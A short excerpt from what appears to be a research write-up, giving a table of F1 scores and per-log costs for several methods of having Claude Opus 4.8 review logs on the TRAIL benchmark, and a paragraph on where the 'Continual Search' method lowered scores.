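| Method, with Claude Opus 4.8 on TRAIL | F1 | Cost per log |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.482 | $1.59 |
| Four readings with a majority vote | 0.430 | $6.52 |
| Vote among four different models | 0.431 | $4.73 |
| Continual Search | 0.543 | $3.43 |

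Continual Search lowered both models' scores on two benchmarks with median lengths of 2,400 and 7,200 tokens. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.516 to 0.437 on the shorter benchmark. Raj and colleagues suggest that the first reading had already covered most of the evidence, so the extra prompts mainly led the model to abandon correct answers. The method also did not improve Claude Opus 4.8's scores on the longest third of the logs in two of the three long benchmarks.
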